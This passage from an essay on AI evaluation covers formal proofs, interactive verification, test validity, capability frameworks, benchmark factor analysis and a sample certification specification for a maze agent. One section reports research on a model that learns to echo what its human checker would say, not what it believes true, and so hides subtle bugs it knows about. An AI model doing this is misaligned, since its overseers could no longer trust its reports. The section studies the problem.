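The network that saw fewer past positions resembled Newton's laws, which need only the last two positions to determine the next. The one that saw more resembled Kepler's laws and predicted orbits more accurately, so a developer choosing by score would pick it. Liu and colleagues expect a Newtonian network to predict better in situations unlike its training data, but they didn't test this. They also showed only that the networks' signals contain the information, not that the networks use it. To test that, they would have to alter the signals and check whether the predictions change, as Nanda and colleagues did.

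### What a proof can cover

An examiner can go beyond inspecting the maze planner and prove that it works. Suppose the planner marks every cell it can reach from the entrance through an open passage, then every cell it can reach from those, and so on. All the cells in each maze are connected, so the planner eventually marks the exit. Its route to the exit never visits a cell twice, so with 25 cells it takes at most 24 moves. The planner therefore solves every maze within the limit. This proof covers all 557,568,000 mazes, whereas 100 successful tests could not rule out a failure rate of about 3 per cent.

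*Formal verification* turns an argument like this into a proof about the actual code, and a computer checks every step. The proof shows that, under stated assumptions, the program meets a *specification*, an exact statement of what it must do. If a sensor misreads a wall, or the specification leaves out something the user cares about, the proof remains valid but the program may not do what the user wants.

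Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no checker can correctly determine for every program whether it solves all mazes. Given any program P, we can build a program Q that first runs P, ignores its output, and then runs the maze planner. Q solves every maze if P eventually stops and none if P runs forever. A checker that worked on every program would therefore determine whether P stops, and Alan Turing had proved that no procedure can do this for every program. A similar argument works for any property of a program's input–output behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

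The theorem rules out only a universal method. We can still prove things about particular programs, as with the planner, and we can ask a narrower question. If each maze has a one-minute time limit, an examiner can run any deterministic program on every maze and stop each run at the limit. That would take at most about 1,060 years on one computer, or less than six weeks on 10,000.

Most neural networks perform a fixed number of calculations for an input of a given size, so they always stop. The obstacle to proving how they behave is the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Verification tools can reason about whole ranges of inputs instead of trying each one. Katz and colleagues (2017) proved safety properties this way for networks with 300 units, designed for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each unit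 is either on or off for a given input, and once the tool fixes the state of every unit, the network reduces to linear equations. There are up to $2^{300}$ combinations of states, and the tool has to rule out most of them without examining each separately. Language models are much larger, and few of the things people want from them have an exact specification.

### Proofs from a developer nobody trusts

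A developer usually has far more data and computing power than an examiner. In an interactive proof, the examiner can use the developer's work without having to trust it. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2021), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, apply this idea to claims that a prediction rule is nearly the best of its kind. If $L(h)$ is the error rate of rule $h$ and $H$ is the set of permitted rules, the developer claims that

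$$L(h) \le \min_{h' \in H} L(h') + \varepsilon$$

The examiner can estimate $L(h)$ from a random sample, but an error rate of 12 per cent could mean that the rule is bad or that the task is hard. She also needs evidence that no other permitted rule does much better.

Suppose a bank predicts that applicants will repay a loan if their credit score is at or above a threshold. The developer proposes a threshold with an error rate of 12 per cent, and points out that 10 per cent of applicants score below 40 but repay, while another 10 per cent score above 60 but default. A threshold of 40 or more is wrong about everyone in the first group, and a lower threshold is wrong about everyone in the second. Every possible threshold therefore has an error rate of at least 10 per cent, so the developer's is within 2 points of the best. The examiner only has to estimate the sizes of the two groups and the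 error rate of the proposed threshold, and a developer who lied about these figures would probably be caught.

With a single threshold, the examiner could easily have found the best rule herself. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for a more complicated set of rules, checking takes far fewer examples than learning. For another set, checking takes almost as many, so help from a developer doesn't always make the examiner's job easier.

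In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum (2025) instead train a model to prove its individual answers. Their example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30, the model outputs 6 and the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 1 × 84. The verifier checks the equation and that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the right-hand side, which equals 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A wrong answer can't pass both checks, whatever model produced it.

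This guarantee covers each accepted answer, whereas an average score doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. The verifier will reject a wrong answer, but the model may get the next question wrong, and its success rate is still an average over some class of questions. A proof about the maze planner covers more, because it shows that the program will succeed on every maze in the specification.

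Neither kind of proof extends to general intelligence, because there is no agreed formal specification of it. Legg and Hutter's formula is exact enough that an examiner could prove a lower limit on an agent's score by adding up its rewards in a few simple environments. But she would first have to choose a reference machine, and critics could accept her proof and still deny that the score measures general intelligence.

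### If the behaviour is good, does the process matter?

Knowing how an agent solves mazes is useful even to someone who only wants them solved. She has seen the agent in a small sample of situations, and knowing its process helps her predict what it will do in the rest. For example, reading the route table's code is enough to predict that it will stand still in maze 101. If two agents behave identically in every situation that will ever arise, the difference between them can't affect her, but she would have to know how they behave in all those situations to rely on this.

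Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe a case in which the sample can't show which of two policies a model has learned. Developers train a model to say whether pieces of computer code are correct, and a human engineer marks its answers without error. The model might learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies earn full marks in training, but they give different answers when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

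Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method has no bias between agents that do equally well in training, it may produce the one that imitates the engineer. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is, and real training methods may be biased towards one policy. But more marks from the same engineer on similar code wouldn't show which policy the model had learned.

The examiner also has to know what the model is trying to do, not just what it believes, since a model that imitates the engineer may know about the bug. Richens and colleagues' method for recovering a world model from an agent's choices doesn't help with this, because it assumes the agent's goal is already known.

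Explanations of how a system works can be wrong too, so they also need to be tested, ideally on predictions that the scores alone wouldn't suggest. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma and colleagues (2023) argued that, on tasks like the 113-hour clock, training tends to produce whichever solution needs smaller parameters. Memorizing needs larger parameters as the number of training pairs grows, while a general method needs about the same size however many there are. They therefore predicted that a network which had already learned the general method would go back to memorizing if it continued training on a small enough set of pairs. When they tried this, accuracy on unseen pairs collapsed.

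## What a valid test of rationality would have to show

Psychologists have long tested explanations by checking their predictions, as Varma and colleagues did in their study of grokking. Psychologists can't look inside a student to see whether a test measures anxiety, so they work out what else should be true if it does, and check.

### Validity belongs to the inference

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) considered it naive to ask whether a test is valid: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." For example, a perfect score on 100 published mazes can support the inference that an agent solves those mazes but still be weak evidence that it can plan.

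If an examiner cares about a specific outcome, such as job performance, she can validate a test by checking whether its scores predict that outcome. If she cares about a specific set of tasks, she can define the set and sample from it. Neither method is enough for a quality that no single outcome or set of tasks defines, such as anxiety, rationality or general intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl call such a quality a *construct*.

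In one of their examples, test scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, ambition becomes a poor explanation. A construct gets its meaning from a network of such predictions. When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the researchers may have run a bad experiment.

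In one of their cases, the psychologist Stanley Porteus found that patients who had undergone brain surgery did worse on his maze test but no worse on ordinary verbal tests. He argued that the mazes were therefore a better measure of planning. An examiner could similarly test a maze agent by disabling the part of its program that supposedly searches for routes. If the score doesn't fall, the agent must be finding its routes some other way.

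Psychologists can begin validating an intelligence test with only a rough idea of who is intelligent. They first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because its results tended to agree with teachers' judgements. Once other evidence had accumulated, they were prepared to trust the test over a teacher who called a high-scoring child stupid.

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* describes two general threats to such inferences. A test may leave out important parts of the construct, or its scores may depend on something irrelevant to it. For example, a musician who already knows the piece scores too high on a sight-reading test, while a poor reader may score too low on a history test with difficult wording. Likewise, the table of stored routes scores too high, and an agent that plans well scores too low if it can't decode the examiner's image format.

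Freiesleben and Zezulka apply a procedure by the testing theorist Michael Kane to machine learning. The examiner states the inference she wants to draw and the conditions under which it would hold. She then collects evidence for and against each condition, and narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

Freiesleben and Zezulka illustrate this with a 2017 competition to predict how the lives of American teenagers had turned out. Researchers submitted 160 models, using survey data from 4,242 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. These low scores may partly reflect limits in the data. The survey recorded three times as many features as there were families, which makes it hard to learn which features matter, and later interviews with 40 of the children and their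 families revealed influences the survey had missed. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore accept only that predictions from the data normally available are likely to be poor, not that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

### From behaviour to rationality

The argument from a good test score to the claim that an agent is rational relies on several inferences. Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, compare these inferences to the spans of a bridge, because the whole argument can fail if one of them does. If the marking is wrong, for example, testing the agent on another thousand mazes doesn't help.

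A valid test must score behaviour in a way that reflects what the examiner cares about. ImageNet's contest counted an answer as correct if the official label was among a model's five guesses. Even when applied without error, this rule could reward the worse answer. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" would get full marks. Five sensible guesses about a dog in a street would get none if they named the wrong breeds of schnauzer.

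The inference from the score to the target class relies on random sampling. The inference from the target class to actual use requires the class to resemble the situations in which people will use the agent. As with the rebuilt ImageNet, rankings often change less than scores when the dataset changes. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a study by Kornblith and colleagues in which 16 ImageNet models kept almost the same order on other image tasks, and other studies in which accuracy dropped sharply after small changes to the images. A buyer choosing between two models may need only the ranking, but one who needs an error rate below 5 per cent can't rely on it. The buyer also has to consider how serious mistakes would be and who would suffer from them.

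The final inference is from performance to a trait such as rationality. A buyer doesn't need this inference if her target class covers everything she will use the agent for. Cronbach and Meehl explain why others do. A counsellor often has to predict what someone will do in a situation nobody has studied, and so has to rely on a general trait. People call an AI system generally intelligent for much the same reason. But this inference requires a theory of what else the trait should lead to, and Freiesleben and Zezulka consider it unclear whether theories of human cognition apply to language models at all.

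### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) addresses Messick's first threat, that a test leaves out part of what it is meant to measure. Its proposed framework divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

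The evaluation has three stages:

1. The examiner gives the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks are private, vary in format and difficulty, and undergo an independent audit.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample is demographically representative of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education.
3. The examiner calculates what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, with a margin of uncertainty.

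The result is a profile of ten percentages, so excellent reasoning can't make up for poor social cognition. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some things most people can do, though they say researchers still have to demonstrate this. They present the framework as a starting point and illustrate it with hypothetical systems. Much of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition still lacks good tests.

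According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the human median on all ten faculties matches the capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the half may be different each time. If the ten abilities were independent in people, a system exactly at every median would outperform only one person in 1,024 on all of them. If scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, it would outperform about 9 per cent of people on all ten.

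A task may also measure different things in people and machines. A question about a historical event tests memory in a person without internet access, but it tests search in a system that can look up the answer. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate whole systems, including built-in tools, because that is what people use. They also want to give the human sample the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer but means the task no longer isolates memory in either group.

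### One ability or several?

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studies how benchmark scores vary together to find out whether benchmarks based on paid professional work measure anything that general test-taking ability doesn't. The data come from a public leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and cover twelve benchmarks and 421 model configurations, each a model with a particular setting, such as its reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", including GDPval, which consists of professional tasks. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

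Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis and tested the question in two ways. The structural test uses *factor analysis*, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. The test keeps a factor only if that factor explains more variation than factors found in random data of the same size. Only one factor passed, so the economic benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own. When Zhu nevertheless extracted three factors, the first explained 74.5 per cent of the variation that the benchmarks shared.

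That factor may not be a general ability. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies rise together because both increase with age, and AI models' scores may rise together because newer models have more of everything, including practice for benchmarks. A model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. When Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark, the factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6 per cent, just short of the 15-point threshold. The 95 per cent interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so it is still very uncertain how much of the factor reflects the date.

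For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77.1 per cent of the variation in the hidden scores, while the three factors explained 80.8 per cent. Using the factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.055), on scores with a variance of 1. The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks.

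Zhu concludes that the two tests disagree and that researchers should report both. The tests disagree partly because their standards differ. With only 96 configurations, a second factor has to be quite strong to stand out from random data, whereas a small improvement in prediction can be detectable. The predictive result held for linear models, which predicted best, but reversed for methods based on decision trees.

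The predictive test doesn't show that economic benchmarks measure a separate ability either. The three factors also predicted most of the other eight benchmarks better than the average did, and the predictors for each economic benchmark always included the other three. Zhu acknowledges that isolating what these benchmarks add would require hiding all four at once or comparing the scores with something outside the leaderboard. The study therefore supports the modest claim that a single score doesn't capture all the differences between models.

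### A specification for the maze agent

The following specification is a made-up example, and another examiner could reasonably choose different numbers. The claim to be tested is that the maze agent's routes average within 5 per cent of the best achievable value.

For each maze, the examiner divides the length of the shortest route by the number of moves the agent takes. An agent that takes 16 moves when the shortest route takes 12 scores 0.75, and one that doesn't reach the exit within 24 moves scores 0. The best achievable average is 1, so the claim is that the agent's average over the target class is at least 0.95.

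| Requirement | Terms for the maze agent | Rival explanation it excludes | Assumption that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target class and permitted changes | All 557,568,000 five-by-five mazes, equally frequent; the exit may move, or four internal walls may disappear | The agent succeeds only on a convenient subset | Users' mazes resemble these |
| Information and computing | Full plan of the maze; one second per maze on a named processor; 10 megabytes for program and data; no network | A complete table of routes, or outside help | The examiner's machine enforces the limits |
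| Known optimum | The examiner's program finds the shortest route by exhaustive search | The agent reaches the exit by long detours | The examiner's program is correct |
| Limits on preparation | At most 10,000 practice mazes | The skill comes from massive practice | Developers count their practice mazes honestly |
| Hidden, fresh mazes | Random draw after the developers hand over the agent; no reuse | Stored answers or adaptation to earlier scores | Nobody can leak or predict the draw |
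| Sample size and pass rule | 3,745 mazes; average of at least 0.97; restart before each maze | A lucky run | The draws are independent |
| Changed rules | Two further samples of 3,745, one with moved exits and one with missing walls; same pass rule | Habits that suit only the original layout | No other change matters to users |
| Coherence checks | Swap entrance and exit in 500 mazes; the two routes must be equally long | Wall-following and similar habits | The agent isn't consistently wrong |
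| Training records | List of practice mazes, earlier versions and test attempts | Secret practice, or the luckiest of many versions | The records are complete |
| Conditions that void the result | A leak, a simulator bug, an unrecorded attempt or any change to the agent | A pass that rests on a broken assumption | Someone notices and reports the problem |
| Expiry date | Twelve months after the test | The mazes people use have changed since the test | They change slowly enough for a yearly test |

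The sample size comes from Hoeffding's one-sided formula. An agent whose true average is below 0.95 has at most a 5 per cent chance of reaching 0.97 on 3,745 random mazes. An agent with a true average of 0.98 will almost certainly pass. Failing the test doesn't refute the claim, because an agent with a true average of 0.96 will almost certainly fail even though the claim is true of it.

Requiring the agent to pass on all three samples doesn't make a false certificate more likely, because an agent that falls short in any one class has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing that class's sample. Repeated attempts do increase the risk, so the examiner needs a record of each one.

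The sample with missing walls tests whether the agent looks for the best route or accepts any route. The original mazes can't test this because each has only one route to the exit that never doubles back, so an agent that accepts the first such route it finds always gets the shortest. When four walls are missing, there are several such routes, and the agent has to compare them to find the shortest.

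The examiner can calculate the optimum this way only because the agent sees the whole maze. If the agent saw only the walls next to it, she would have to compare it with the best policy for that limited information, which is much harder to calculate.

The coherence check compares the lengths of an agent's trips in each direction, so it can be run without knowing the shortest route. The shortest route is equally long both ways, but an agent that follows the left-hand wall might take 12 moves one way and 36 back, because the two trips can be different parts of the same 48-move tour. An agent can pass this check by making the same detour both ways, so the check supplements the comparison with the shortest route.

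Some of the requirements matter only to someone who wants to infer that the agent plans. A customer who only wants good routes has no reason to object to a complete table of routes, which would have a perfect average. Such a table is feasible. Only 8,512 routes cross a five-by-five grid from corner to corner without revisiting a cell, so 14 bits identify a route and the whole table fits in about a gigabyte. The 10-megabyte limit rules out the table, and the limit on practice makes it harder to learn the skill from examples alone. Neither limit makes the estimate of the average more accurate.

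The pass rule is based on an average, so an agent that plans perfectly in 98 per cent of mazes and stands still in the rest would very probably pass the main test. A customer who can't accept this should add a separate limit on the share of unsolved mazes.

### Replacing "mazes" with "all cognitive tasks"

At one second per maze, the three main samples take the agent about three hours. If the claim were instead that an agent comes within 5 per cent of the best achievable value on *all cognitive tasks*, the examiner couldn't meet the first requirement, because she has no list of these tasks to sample from. The ten faculties could serve as headings for such a list, but they don't determine how often each kind of task should occur or how much it should count.

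*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about language models to this problem. Some experts call the models intelligent because they can do so many things, while others deny it because they give more weight to planning or efficiency. More test results won't resolve a disagreement about what counts as intelligence. *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues) goes further and calls the search for a single test, or even a standard set of tests, futile. It argues for a theory of tasks that would help examiners build a suitable test for each purpose.

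The examiner also no longer knows the optimum, and so cannot tell whether a system is within 5 per cent of it. No search program can calculate the best possible business plan or the best treatment for every patient. Burnell and colleagues compare systems with people instead, which is practical but doesn't show how close a system comes to the optimum. A system might multiply ten-digit numbers better than 99 per cent of people can in their heads and still get most of the answers wrong.

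Changed rules cause a similar difficulty. The maze examiner could name two changes and sample from each, but nobody can list every way a cognitive task might change. Testing some surprising changes gives useful evidence about how the agent adapts, including how much practice it needs, but it doesn't certify that the agent can adapt to other kinds of change.

Other requirements would be possible but expensive. If a typical task takes a skilled person eight hours, one human solution to each of 3,745 tasks would take about 15 working years, and solutions from 100 people per task would take about 1,500. The specification allows the examiner to use each task only once, so she would have to pay for new tasks each time. Limits on preparation would be hard to enforce for a language model already trained on much of the internet, and she would need training records that commercial developers seldom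 share.

The rule that any change to the agent voids the result is easy to apply to a maze program. But Bieger and colleagues argue that a general-purpose system has to keep learning to handle situations its designers didn't foresee. Under the rule, a certificate for a fixed version would lapse as soon as the system learned something. They recommend measuring the learning itself, including how fast a system learns, how much it retains, and whether new knowledge interferes with old. An examiner could freeze a copy to test its current skill, but she would need a separate argument that the skill survives further learning.

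Coherence checks, by contrast, remain fairly easy to run. An expiry date is easy to add, and it matters more for a broad claim, which can become outdated in more ways. In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, Messick (1990) describes validity as a matter of degree that new findings can strengthen or weaken. A newly discovered shortcut could therefore be a reason to withdraw a certificate before it expires.

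A company can test whether an agent handles refund requests well more easily than an examiner can test an agent on all cognitive tasks. The company can collect requests that arrive after the developers have handed over the agent, draw a random sample, and have experienced staff agree on the right decisions. It can also state the refund policy, the information available and the cost of each kind of mistake. It must still assume that future requests will resemble the sample, which may stop being true once customers learn what gets the agent to approve a refund.
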